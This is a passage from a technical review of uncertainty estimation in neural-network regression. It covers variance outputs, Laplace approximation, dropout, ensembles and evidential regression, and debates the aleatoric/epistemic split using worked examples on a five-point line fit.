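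Another remedy is to use held-out data, as Nix and Weigend did in their second phase. Jordahn and colleagues measured the effect of this. The table gives the average negative log density on test data (lower is better) for two tasks, predicting an electron energy level of molecules and predicting people's ages from photographs. Rescaling multiplies all the predicted variances by one constant, chosen on held-out data.

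| method | energy, as trained | energy, rescaled | age, as trained | age, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary loss | 281 | −1.94 | 27.4 | 3.37 |
| β-weighted loss | 62 | −1.92 | 12.1 | 3.32 |
| variance fitted afterwards on held-out data | – | −1.96 | – | 3.25 |

A score of 281 means that the errors were typically more than 20 predicted standard deviations. β-weighting reduced this overconfidence but did not eliminate it. However, the predicted variances were often in the right order across cases, so rescaling them by a single constant removed most of the overconfidence.

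For the method in the last row, Jordahn and colleagues first trained a network to predict only the mean, then fitted simple variance outputs to its errors on held-out data, using values from the network's intermediate layers. On one molecular property, this method outperformed the networks that had learned the mean and variance together, with only 200 held-out molecules. β-weighting did better on a data set of Californian house prices.

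*Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that estimate a simulation's parameters from its output. Cross-fitting trains the variance on errors for examples that the mean network has not seen. β-weighting closed less than a tenth of the gap in log-likelihood between the standard method and cross-fitting. Networks trained with another modified loss also remained overconfident.

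When a straight line is fitted to five points with noise variance σ², the squared residuals average 0.6σ², but the squared errors on held-out readings at the same inputs average 1.4σ². The 0.4σ² above the noise variance is the average variance of the fitted line. A variance output trained on held-out data therefore includes some epistemic uncertainty, but it doesn't separate this from the noise, and it can include it only where there are held-out data.

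### The variance output outside the data

The loss contains terms only for the training inputs. At other inputs, the predicted variance is whatever the fitted function gives. Networks often predict the logarithm of the variance to keep the variance positive. In a ReLU network, that logarithm, like any other output, continues in a straight line far from the training data.

Suppose the noise standard deviation falls from 0.3 at x = −2 to 0.1 at x = 2, and the network learns this as a straight line in ln σ². At x = 10 it predicts a standard deviation of 0.011. If the noise rises from 0.1 to 0.3 instead, the network predicts 2.7, even though the experimenter knows equally little about x = 10 in both cases.

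*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) shows that layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a network, can keep the network's outputs bounded outside the training data. But the predicted variance can still be far too small there.

Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, force the variance to a preset value η far from the data. They choose a set of points to represent the training inputs and calculate the distance δ from a new input to the nearest one. The predicted variance is then

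(1 − ν(δ)) · σ²(x) + ν(δ) · η

The function ν is almost 0 at a distance of zero and rises to 1 at large distances. Near the data, the variance is the network's own output, and far away it is η. This imitates a Gaussian process, whose variance returns to its prior value away from the data.

The analyst has to choose η, as with that prior. If the mean continues along the line fitted to the five points, the 95 percent interval at x = 10 runs from 3.6 to 7.6 with η = 1 and from 5.0 to 6.2 with η = 0.1. We can't tell from the five observations which value of η is better.

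Detlefsen and colleagues combined this rule with three other changes, including a Student t distribution and training on groups of neighboring points. The combination had the best test log-likelihood on 10 of 13 data sets. When they tested the changes separately on four data sets, the Student t distribution and the neighboring points helped most. The rule for distant inputs probably couldn't help much, since standard test sets contain few such inputs.

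Jordahn and colleagues tested whether variance outputs without such a rule rise for unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks on one collection of molecules and applied them to molecules from another. With the ordinary loss, a molecule from the new collection had a 68 to 93 percent probability of getting a larger variance than one from the old collection, depending on the property being predicted. β-weighting gave almost the same range. A third method stops the variance output from influencing what the rest of the network learns. With this method, the probability was only 40 percent for one property, no better than chance. The molecules were the same for every property, so a low variance was not reliable evidence that a molecule was familiar.

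Even with a well-chosen η, the variance output includes uncertainty about the mean as if it were independent noise in each observation. The variance output would therefore understate the error in an average of many readings, because they all share the same error in the mean. Avoiding this requires a separate estimate of the uncertainty in the mean. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) proposes training a mean network first, then a variance network with the mean held fixed, and finally a Bayesian network that keeps the noise estimate fixed and adds the epistemic uncertainty.

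## Estimating parameter uncertainty in neural networks

A network that predicts the noise level still gives only one estimate of the mean at each input. To find out how wrong that estimate might be, we need to know which other weights fit the data about as well. The Bayesian posterior gives us this information, and we can calculate it exactly for a straight line with Gaussian noise. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior of a realistic neural network, so researchers use substitutes. These differ in what they vary and hold fixed, and can give very different uncertainty estimates for the same data.

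### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

The log posterior of a straight line is quadratic in the coefficients, so the posterior is Gaussian. A network's output is not linear in its weights, because each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by its own weights and applies a nonlinear function. Its posterior therefore has no standard form, and normalizing it requires integrating over all the weights at once. A network with one input, four hidden layers of 100 units and two outputs has 30,702 weights. Trying every combination of just two values per weight would take about 10⁹²⁴² evaluations.

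The posterior also has many separate peaks. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, so each peak has a vast number of exact copies. The copies are harmless because they make the same predictions. But other peaks can correspond to different functions that fit the data about equally well but make different predictions away from it.

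Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can sample from the posterior without normalizing it, but it is slow for large networks and can miss whole peaks.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian around a single peak:

1. Train the network with a prior on its weights, to find the most probable weights θ*.
2. Calculate the second derivatives of the negative log posterior at θ*, which measure how sharply it curves in each direction.
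3. Invert this matrix to get the covariance Σ of the weights.
4. Treat the output as a linear function of the weights near θ*. Its variance at x is then J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ, where J(x) contains the derivative of the output with respect to each weight.

The last formula is the parameter term from Bayesian linear regression, with J(x) in place of φ(x)ᵀ. The approximation is exact for a straight line with known noise.

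To illustrate the steps with a single weight, suppose we fit y = 1.0 + w²x to the five points, with a noise variance of 0.04 and a flat prior. The best slope is still 0.46, so w is either 0.678 or −0.678, and the posterior has two peaks. At the positive peak the curvature is 460, so the variance of w is 1/460. The derivative of the output with respect to w is 2wx, which is 13.6 at x = 10, so the variance of the line's height there is 13.6²/460 = 0.40. Fitting the slope directly gives the same variance. The approximation leaves out the second peak, but this doesn't change the result here because both peaks give the same line.

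*Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks* (Immer, Palumbo and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to networks that model noise varying with the input. If such a network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², the loss curves downward in the variance direction wherever the squared error is less than half the predicted variance. The curvature matrix may then fail to give valid parameter variances. Immer and colleagues avoid this by having the network output μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), which determine the mean and variance.

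The size of the curvature matrix is another obstacle, since a network with 30,702 weights has a matrix with more than 900 million entries. For larger problems, Immer and colleagues treat each layer separately and approximate its part of the matrix by combining two small matrices. A layer connecting 100 units to 100 others then requires about 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million. This approximation ignores correlations between weights in different layers.

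Their predictive variance is

J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ + σ²(x)

where J(x) now refers to the mean. The first term is epistemic and the second is the network's noise estimate. That estimate is still a plug-in value, so the formula leaves out uncertainty about the noise level.

The table shows average test log-likelihoods (higher is better) for four of the eight standard data sets in their comparison. "Best fit" uses only the most probable weights, and "Laplace" adds the parameter term for the same network.

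| data set | mean and variance outputs, best fit | with Laplace | alternative outputs, best fit | with Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | −6.03 | −2.47 | −2.51 | −2.36 |
| energy needs of buildings | −0.97 | −0.46 | −0.65 | −0.71 |
| ship propulsion | −10.9 | 6.38 | 6.68 | 6.66 |
| resistance of yachts | −1.27 | −0.05 | −0.60 | −0.51 |

Adding the term for parameter uncertainty improved the networks with ordinary outputs on all eight data sets and the networks with the alternative outputs on six. The gain was largest where the best fit alone was badly overconfident.

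The gain was much smaller on an image task, in which networks estimated how far a picture of a digit or a piece of clothing had been rotated, with noise that depended on what the picture showed. Immer and colleagues chose a separate prior width for each layer by maximizing an approximate marginal likelihood. This raised the log-likelihood by 0.02 to 0.25 compared with tuning on held-out data, while the parameter term added only 0.01 or 0.02.

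The Laplace approximation varies the weights around one optimum and keeps the data and the network's design fixed. Immer and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only one of the posterior's peaks.

### Dropout at prediction time

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at every step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout also switches units off during prediction, when all of them would normally be active. It runs the same input through the network many times and uses the variance of the predicted means to estimate epistemic uncertainty. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani interpreted this procedure as an approximation to Bayesian inference.

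Only the selection of active units varies. The trained weights, the data and the dropout rate stay fixed.

The spread of predictions under dropout depends on how the prediction is divided among the network's units. Suppose the prediction of 5.6 at x = 10 is the sum of equal contributions from 100 units, and dropout switches off each unit with probability 0.2, scaling up the rest to compensate. The prediction then has a standard deviation of 0.28. With ten equally contributing units instead, the standard deviation is 0.89.

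At a fixed dropout rate, the spread need not shrink with more data as it should. If every observation were repeated 100 times, the average training loss would be the same function of the weights, so the best weights and the spread would stay the same.

### Ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks that train on the same data from different random starting weights, usually seeing the data in a different order too. If each of M networks predicts a mean μₘ(x) and a noise variance σₘ²(x), the variance of the combined prediction is

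(1/M) Σ σₘ²(x) + (1/M) Σ (μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))²

where μ̄(x) is the average of the predicted means. This is the law of total variance with equal weight on each network: the mean of the predicted variances (noise) plus the variance of the predicted means (epistemic uncertainty).

For example, three invented networks might make these predictions after training on the five points:

| | x = 0: mean | noise variance | x = 10: mean | noise variance |
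|---|---|---|---|---|
| network A | 0.97 | 0.03 | 5.0 | 0.02 |
| network B | 1.00 | 0.04 | 5.6 | 0.04 |
| network C | 1.03 | 0.05 | 6.2 | 0.09 |
| average | 1.00 | 0.04 | 5.6 | 0.05 |
| variance of the means | 0.0006 | | 0.24 | |

The total variance is 0.0406 at x = 0, nearly all of it from noise. At x = 10 it is 0.05 + 0.24 = 0.29, most of it from disagreement between the networks. Dividing by M gives the exact variance for these three networks, but it underestimates the variance over all possible starts by a third on average, for the same reason that RSS/N underestimates the noise. Dividing by M − 1 would give 0.36 instead of 0.24 at x = 10.

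Models trained from different starting points don't always make different predictions. The five points have a single least-squares line, so every straight-line model in an ensemble would end up at 1.0 + 0.46x. The variance of the means would be zero everywhere, although the parameter term at x = 10 is about 0.41.

In a bootstrapped ensemble, each network has its own initial weights and trains on its own random sample of the training data. Even linear models trained this way would disagree, because different samples produce different slopes.

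Disagreement among the networks is also a poor measure of the error in an ensemble's average prediction, which is what analysts usually report. Averaging largely cancels the effects of the random starts, but the variance of the means doesn't shrink as the ensemble grows, because it describes how much individual networks differ from one another. The average still contains any error caused by the particular data set that all the networks share, and a deep ensemble can't measure that error.

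### Retraining on new data

One way to check these estimates is to repeat the whole experiment. Jiménez and colleagues did this with their synthetic sine data, drawing 20 data sets from the true distribution and training networks from 10 random starts on each. They call the resulting distribution of predictions the reference distribution. Its variance has two parts:

(average variance between starts on the same data set) + (variance between data sets of the average prediction)

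They also used records of New York taxi trips, for which the true distribution is unknown. They divided 1.2 million trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration.

The table gives the epistemic variance averaged over the test inputs. The taxi figure for the reference follows from the differences that Jiménez and colleagues report.

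| | sine data, 100 points | sine data, 500 points | taxi trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.0129 |
| deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.0083 |
| bootstrapped ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0082 |
| dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.0106 |
| mean-field variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.0055 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.0137 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.1148 |

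Jiménez and colleagues conclude that every method they tested gave estimates systematically below the reference. The averages support this for ensembles and dropout, but the estimates from the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are above the reference in every column, sometimes by a factor of 50 or more. They attribute the high values to a failure to learn the function from little data. The settings may also have contributed. On the sine data, the Laplace calculation assumed a noise value of 2, which is higher than the true noise at any point and widens the posterior.

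Bayesian methods estimate the posterior given one data set, which need not equal the spread of estimates over repeated data sets. The two agree for a straight line with a flat prior and known noise, but an informative prior can make them differ.

The taxi data support the claim that deep ensembles capture variation from the training procedure but not from the data. Variation between starts accounted for about 0.0096 of the reference variance, close to the ensemble's variance of 0.0083. Variation between data sets accounted for the remaining 0.0033.

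On the sine data, that explains only part of the gap. Variation between starts was the larger component at almost every input, but the ensemble's variance was only a sixth of the total with 100 points and less than a third with 500. The ensemble must therefore have missed some of the procedural variation too. The bootstrapped ensemble did no better, even though its networks trained on different samples. Jiménez and colleagues point out that resampling can't produce observations outside the original data set.

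Dropout's variance hardly changed between 100 and 500 points, while the reference variance fell by about two thirds. One would expect this if the dropout rate largely determines dropout's spread.

The reference takes too much computation for routine use, since it required 200 networks for the sine data and 500 for the taxi trips. It also leaves out the misfit that all the networks share.

### When disagreement depends on the starting weights

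Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that ensemble disagreement can be far too small or far too large. Which happens depends on whether the training objective has one best solution or many.

Disagreement within an ensemble can be too small when its networks train on many simulated tasks. Each network takes a whole data set as input and predicts a new case. Suppose each task has a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and the data don't show which. The best prediction for the next toss is then a 0.5 probability of heads. If the networks were samples from the posterior, about half would predict 0.1 and half would predict 0.9. But with enough training, every network learns to predict 0.5, and the disagreement disappears.

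Young proves that this happens whenever the objective has a unique minimum that the networks can represent, training approaches that minimum from nearly any start, and the measure of disagreement is bounded, continuous and zero when all the members agree. In the coin example, the true epistemic uncertainty, measured by mutual information, stays at 0.368 nats. When Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this example, their estimate fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. Even the early value came from the random starting weights and was unrelated to the coin.

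The opposite problem occurs when many parameter values fit the data equally well. The term v · max(0, x − 3), which we added to the straight line earlier, is zero at all five observed inputs. Gradient descent therefore never changes v, and each ensemble member keeps its random starting value. If these values have standard deviation α, the term adds 49α² to the variance at x = 10. The added variance is 0.49 for α = 0.1 and 49 for α = 1, even though the data and the fit are the same.

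Young's theorem applies to linear regression with more weights than observations and no noise. Gradient descent changes the weights only within the span of the training inputs. The ensemble's variance at a new input is therefore α² times the squared length of the part of that input outside this span. The exact Bayesian variance has the same form, with the prior standard deviation τ in place of α. The ensemble's variance is thus (α/τ)² times the Bayesian variance, and this factor can be arbitrarily large or small.

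An experiment with 60 weights, 20 observations and ensembles of 256 members matched this formula with a median error of 1.9 percent. The starting scale α ranged from about 0.03 to 10, and the ensemble gave the correct variance only where α equaled τ.

This second failure can be fixed in principle. As Young notes, Osband and colleagues had already shown that ensembles can sample the posterior if their starting weights are drawn from the prior and training stays anchored to those weights. The analyst must then choose the prior's scale deliberately, as with any prior.

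Young suggests that practical ensembles, with limited training and early stopping, fall between the two cases, but the theorems do not cover them. On the taxi data, the deep ensemble's variance was about two thirds of the reference variance, so neither extreme occurred. The theorems show that an ensemble's variance is not guaranteed to be this close to the reference.

### Evidential regression

Evidential regression tries to get both kinds of uncertainty from one network in a single pass. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, train a network to output four numbers at each input, γ, ν, α and β. These describe a distribution over the mean and the variance:

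σ² ~ inverse-gamma(α, β) and μ ~ Gaussian(γ, σ²/ν)

The prediction is γ, the estimated noise variance is β/(α − 1) and the estimated epistemic variance is β/(ν(α − 1)). One can read ν as the number of imaginary observations supporting the mean, since the average of ν real observations would also have variance σ²/ν.

Averaging over μ and σ² gives a Student t distribution for the outcome, and the network is trained by maximum likelihood under that distribution. The loss also contains a penalty, λ|y − γ|(2ν + α), which lowers the evidence the network outputs where its prediction is wrong.

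Amini and colleagues compared their method with dropout and ensembles of five networks. On nine standard data sets, its average log-likelihood was the best or within the margin of error of the best, and it took about a third of the others' time or less. On a task of estimating distances in photographs of rooms, its calibration error was 0.033, against 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. It also gave higher uncertainty to outdoor driving scenes than to rooms, separating the two almost perfectly, although its training data included no outdoor images. Amini and colleagues named tuning λ as a main limitation.

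But the likelihood can't determine how to divide the uncertainty between noise and the mean. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, point out that ν and β affect the t distribution only through β(1 + ν)/ν. With α = 3, for example, these three settings give exactly the same density to every possible outcome:

| ν | β | noise estimate | epistemic estimate | sum |
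|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.055 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.119 | 0.059 | 0.001 | 0.06 |

The data can determine the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but not how it is split between them. The penalty selects a split by favoring a smaller ν whenever the error is nonzero. Fully minimizing the loss would therefore push ν toward zero and label nearly all the uncertainty epistemic, whatever the data.

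In practice, training stops long before that. The penalty pushes ν down in proportion to the error, so ν falls fastest where the network is slow to learn the mean. Meinert and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments, fitting 50 networks to the curve x³ with a noise standard deviation of 3. They found that errors in the earliest stages of training largely determined the final ν, so the epistemic estimate mainly reflected how quickly the network had converged in each region. The estimate did rise outside the training data, as Amini and colleagues had reported. But the estimated noise standard deviation never rose much above 0.7, even though the width of the t distribution was close to the correct value of 3.

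Meinert and colleagues recommend using that width as the noise estimate and 1/√ν as a relative indicator of epistemic uncertainty. The new noise estimate isn't always reliable either. In the same 12 experiments, Nevin and colleagues found that it matched the true noise in only 2, while their ensembles matched it in 7. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) identifies another fault. Where the predicted uncertainty is very high, the gradient vanishes, so the network stops learning from those observations. The paper adds a further penalty to correct this.

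*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proves a related result for classification. Suppose a learner outputs a distribution over a coin's probability of heads, and its loss on each toss is the average loss over that distribution. The usual losses are convex, so the loss from predicting the average probability is never higher than the loss from spreading the distribution over several probabilities. The learner therefore minimizes its loss by putting all the distribution's weight on the observed frequency of heads, whether there were ten tosses or 100,000.

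A penalty for overconfidence can prevent this, but the estimated uncertainty then depends on the strength of the penalty. After ten tosses of a fair coin, a penalty coefficient of 10⁻⁵ still gave complete certainty, while a coefficient of 10 gave an almost uniform distribution, with an entropy of 9.96 bits out of a maximum of 9.97. Bengs and colleagues prove that the method fails when the coefficient is too low or too high, but they concede that their proofs may not cover a range in between.

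The same difficulty arises in regression. The outcome in each training example is evidence about how y varies at x, but no example includes the correct uncertainty about the mean, which depends on how much data the network was trained on.

### Ranking inputs by uncertainty

Meinert and colleagues still defend evidential regression as a heuristic. They argue that if a system hands cases with high uncertainty to a person, the exact uncertainty value matters less than whether it is high for the right cases. The same defense applies to ensembles and dropout. For example, an ensemble that reports a sixth of the correct variance at every input still ranks the inputs correctly by variance.

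Researchers often test such rankings by checking whether unfamiliar inputs get higher values, or whether errors fall when the system declines the most uncertain cases. These tests can show that a method is useful for a particular purpose on inputs like those tested. They can't detect a scale error, because multiplying every variance by 100 leaves the order unchanged.

A good ranking is also weak evidence that a method has measured epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues point out that declining uncertain cases works best with total uncertainty, so a noise estimate can do well on that test. How well a method detects unfamiliar inputs depends partly on how those inputs differ from the training data.

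Meinert and colleagues re-examined the distance estimates from photographs and found that the original epistemic estimate was nearly the same as the width of the t distribution, which mostly measures noise. Their own indicator, 1/√ν, was less helpful. They then trained an ordinary network with mean and variance outputs, which has no epistemic term. With longer training, its predicted noise became less well calibrated but better at distinguishing outdoor scenes from rooms.

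Some decisions depend on the actual sizes of the two variances. Suppose the noise variance is 0.04 and a method reports a parameter term of 0.01 at the input of interest. More observations could then remove at most 20 percent of the predictive variance, and buying a better instrument might be wiser. But if the correct parameter term is 0.06, more observations could remove up to 60 percent. The inputs could have the same ranking in both cases, so the ranking alone is not enough to make this choice.

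## Does the division into aleatoric and epistemic hold up?

Buying a better instrument can be wise when noise makes up most of the predictive variance, because it reduces aleatoric uncertainty. Yet textbooks usually describe this uncertainty as irreducible. Critics have found similar problems with two other common claims, that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate and that the two kinds add up to the total. The straight-line fit to five points is simple enough that we can check each objection by calculation.

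### Noise that another variable explains

Suppose the laboratory's heater was on for the readings at x = −2, 0 and 2 and off for the other two. Fitting a line with a separate intercept for each setting gives 1.13 + 0.46x with the heater on and 0.80 + 0.46x with it off.

| | x only | x and heater |
|---|---|---|
| residual sum of squares | 0.144 | 0.011 |
| estimated noise variance | 0.048 | 0.005 |
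| 95 percent interval at x = 0 | ±0.76 | ±0.36 (heater on) |

The second model predicts most of the scatter that the first treats as noise. The evidence for the heater is modest. A variable picked in advance would fit this well by chance about 4 percent of the time, and an analyst who tried many variables would probably find one that did.

*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) summarizes a general argument that the engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen drew from such cases in 2009. While an engineer is still looking for further variables, the leftover scatter is epistemic. When she stops looking, it becomes aleatoric, until someone thinks of another variable to measure. On this view, the labels only indicate which uncertainties the modeler intends to reduce. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) likewise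 calls the boundary a decision about where to stop refining the model.

One can reply that the two models describe different distributions. If the heater runs half the time regardless of x, the estimates above give y a variance of 0.033 given x and 0.005 given both x and the heater setting, and both can be correct. Aleatoric uncertainty is defined here in terms of the distribution of y given x, so it has a definite value once the analyst has specified what x contains.

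Kirchhof and colleagues anticipate this reply with the example of a chatbot. Its input is the conversation so far, and it can ask a follow-up question before answering. What the user says next reduces the uncertainty about the right answer, although the set of possible inputs stays the same. The uncertainty is therefore irreducible only if the chatbot has to answer from the present conversation. The definition still works for each conversation separately, but the designer can't tell from it whether asking another question would help.

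Some noise may have no hidden cause. Haußmann and colleagues point out that "aleatoric" covers both noise that a richer model could explain, as in the heater example, and randomness that is part of the underlying theory, such as the moment when a radioactive atom decays in quantum mechanics.

Adding a variable also leaves more combinations of inputs without data. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates this with two classes of points that only a second feature separates. In the heater example, the five readings cover all five inputs but only five of the ten combinations of input and heater setting. Predictions for the other five combinations rely on the assumption that the heater shifts the line by the same amount at every input.

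The extra coefficient also raises the parameter term at x = 0 from a fifth of the noise variance to a third when the heater is on, or a half when it is off. But the estimated noise variance is now nine times smaller, so the parameter term still falls in absolute size. Adding an input can therefore reduce epistemic uncertainty, contrary to the usual warning.

### Data that never settle the question

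Kendall and Gal described epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that enough data can remove, but Young constructs a case in which unlimited training data remove none of it.

There are two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden fair coin toss, J, which happens once. At input 1, the label always equals J. At input 0, every label is a new coin toss, independent of J. All the training data come from input 0, and the task is to predict the label at input 1.

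The labels at input 0 contain no information about J, so after a million of them the prediction is still a 0.5 probability for each outcome. None of this uncertainty is aleatoric, because anyone who knew J could predict the label with certainty. The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, the mutual information between the label and J, stays at ln 2 nats, or one bit. A single label from input 1 would reduce it to zero.

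Young concludes that the field's two usual claims about epistemic uncertainty, that it is the mutual information and that it is the part of the uncertainty that vanishes with more training data, are inconsistent. In this example, all of the uncertainty is epistemic under the first claim and none of it is under the second.

The same thing happens with a straight line if every observation is at x = 0. The least-squares formula for the slope then gives 0/0. With the standard normal priors and known noise variance of 0.04 from the earlier Bayesian calculation, the parameter terms are:

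| observations | parameter term at x = 0 | parameter term at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.000 | 101.0 |
| 5 at x = 0 | 0.008 | 100.008 |
| 5,000 at x = 0 | 0.00001 | 100.000 |
| 5 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 10 | 0.008 | 0.040 |

Enough readings at x = 0 determine the intercept to any precision, but the slope keeps its prior variance of 1, which contributes 100 to the variance of the prediction at x = 10. One reading at x = 10 removes nearly all of that contribution.

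Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts instead of two. After five readings at x = 0, the predictive variance at x = 10 splits as follows:

- 0.04 is aleatoric.
- 0.008 is sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which more readings at x = 0 would remove.
- 100 is mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which only readings somewhere else would remove.

For the original five inputs, between −2 and 2, the third part is zero if the true relationship is a straight line, because repeating those readings determines the slope. It reappears in more flexible models. When we added the term v · max(0, x − 3) to the line, the parameter term at x = 10 rose to 49.4. Repeating the five readings would eventually reduce it to 49, but no further.

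Real data sets usually contain a few observations from the neglected region, but Young shows that they may not help much. Suppose labels at input 1 match J nine times out of ten, and one training case in a thousand has input 1. Young's bound implies that, on average, at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty remains after 780 observations.

Most researchers would probably say that some data could reduce epistemic uncertainty in principle, not that more data of any kind must. Young accepts this reply but points out that it makes reducibility depend on which data one may collect, and that common practice relies on the stronger assumption that more data from the usual source will reduce the uncertainty. For example, some systems collect more cases from that source when epistemic uncertainty is high, and some papers validate an estimate by showing that it falls as the training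 set grows. An experimenter can't determine from a single epistemic figure whether she needs more of the same data or a different kind.

Young also proves that more training data can increase the epistemic term. In the example, two candidate Gaussian processes are identical between −3 and 3 but have different variances outside that range. Increasing the number of observations within the range from 2 to 32 raised the epistemic term at x = 4 from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. Each candidate's prediction at x = 4 narrows with more data, so an outcome there would provide more evidence about which candidate is right.

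This result is less paradoxical than it sounds because Young's epistemic term here covers only the choice between the two candidates. Uncertainty about the function within each candidate goes into the aleatoric term. If the epistemic term also included that uncertainty, further observations couldn't raise the term on average.

### Nine definitions

Kirchhof and colleagues list nine ways in which researchers have defined or replaced the two terms. Four are definitions of epistemic uncertainty. Applied to the Bayesian straight line at x = 10, they give four different kinds of answer:

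| epistemic uncertainty as | for the line at x = 10 |
|---|---|
| the range of models that still fit | slopes from 0.33 to 0.58, the same at every x |
| disagreement between the models' predictions | a variance of 0.406 |
| distance from the training data | 8 units beyond the last observation |
| total uncertainty minus aleatoric | 0.446 − 0.040 = 0.406 |

The second and fourth agree here because variances add. The first two can move in opposite directions. Suppose an experimenter knows the intercept is 1.0 and considers every slope between 0.40 and 0.52 equally probable. The variance of the line's height at x = 10 is then 0.12. If she learns the slope is either 0.40 or 0.52, she rules out nearly every slope, but the variance rises to 0.36.

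Kirchhof and colleagues give an example from classification, in which a learner has ruled out every probability for an outcome except 0 and 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible if measured by how much the remaining candidates disagree. But it should be close to zero under axioms from Wimmer and colleagues, which tie epistemic uncertainty to the number of candidates that remain.

Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty differ on whether it includes misfit, the error caused by choosing the wrong type of model. Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as the error that the best model of the chosen type would still make with unlimited data. Others define it as the variance of the outcome at each input. If the outcomes at the five inputs are exactly x², the best straight line has an average squared error of 2.8, so the aleatoric uncertainty is 2.8 by the first definition and zero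 by the second. Under the definitions used here, the 2.8 is epistemic, as it is for Hüllermeier and Waegeman.

### Do the two parts add up?

Gruber and colleagues, whom Kirchhof and colleagues quote, argue from the prediction interval that even for a linear model one can't split the total uncertainty into a sum of noise and estimation error. For the five points at x = 10, noise alone would give a half-width of 0.70 and uncertainty about the line alone 2.23. These add up to 2.92 (before rounding), but the actual half-width is 2.33.

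This shows only that the widths of intervals don't add. The aleatoric and epistemic variances still sum to the total variance in any model where they are finite, by the law of total variance.

A more serious problem is that the two terms are not independent. In the exact interval, both are proportional to the noise variance, so a noisier instrument would increase both. The noise level also has to be estimated from the data, and with only five points, most of the "noise" term in the Bayesian calculation came from not knowing that level. Hüllermeier and colleagues, as quoted by Kirchhof and colleagues, make the general point that anyone who is epistemically uncertain is also uncertain about the amount of aleatoric uncertainty.

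### Estimates that rise and fall together

If aleatoric and epistemic estimates measure different things, they should sometimes disagree about which cases are uncertain. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested this on image classification in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). They used the entropy version of the split, in which the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the plausible predictions and the epistemic part is the mutual information. They computed both estimates for every image with each of twelve methods, including deep ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation.

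On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. A rank correlation of 1 means that both estimates put the images in the same order. On the smaller CIFAR-10 collection, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. Kirchhof and colleagues give the range as 0.8 to 0.999.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be correlated even if they are distinct. Ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet, so a model should be more uncertain about them in both ways. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an estimate from an ordinary network and one from a detector that measures how far an image is from the training images in the network's internal representation. The detector recognized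 corrupted images better than any other method, but it had trained on the same type of corruption, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was stronger.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2026) report a more favorable result for mutual information, the standard measure. In their experiments, it was the best measure for detecting unfamiliar inputs, though others did better on other tasks. This suggests that the epistemic estimate contains some information that the aleatoric estimate does not.

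The correlations may also be partly specific to classification. When a classifier puts nearly all the probability on one class, the total entropy is close to zero, so its aleatoric and epistemic parts must be too. In the linear model, by contrast, the noise variance stays at 0.04 however small the parameter term becomes.

Kirchhof and colleagues cite Valdenegro-Toro and Mori, who found that estimates of aleatoric uncertainty are unreliable for unfamiliar inputs, particularly in regression.

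### Uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues object that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" stand for too many quantities, and they propose starting from a decision instead. Someone has to choose an action a without knowing a quantity z, and a loss function ℓ(a, z) measures how bad each choice is. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss under the person's current beliefs, and that expected loss is the person's uncertainty.

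For squared loss this gives back the variance. Suppose the action is to name a single number as the prediction of z. For any number a,

E[(a − z)²] = Var(z) + (a − E[z])²

The second term is zero when a is the mean of z, leaving an expected loss of Var(z). For the Bayesian straight line at x = 10, the best prediction is 5.57 and the expected loss is the predictive variance, 0.446. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the median, also 5.57, but the expected loss is 0.53. If the action is to state a probability distribution and the loss is its negative log density at the outcome, the lowest expected loss is the entropy. The choice between variance and entropy therefore depends on the decision.

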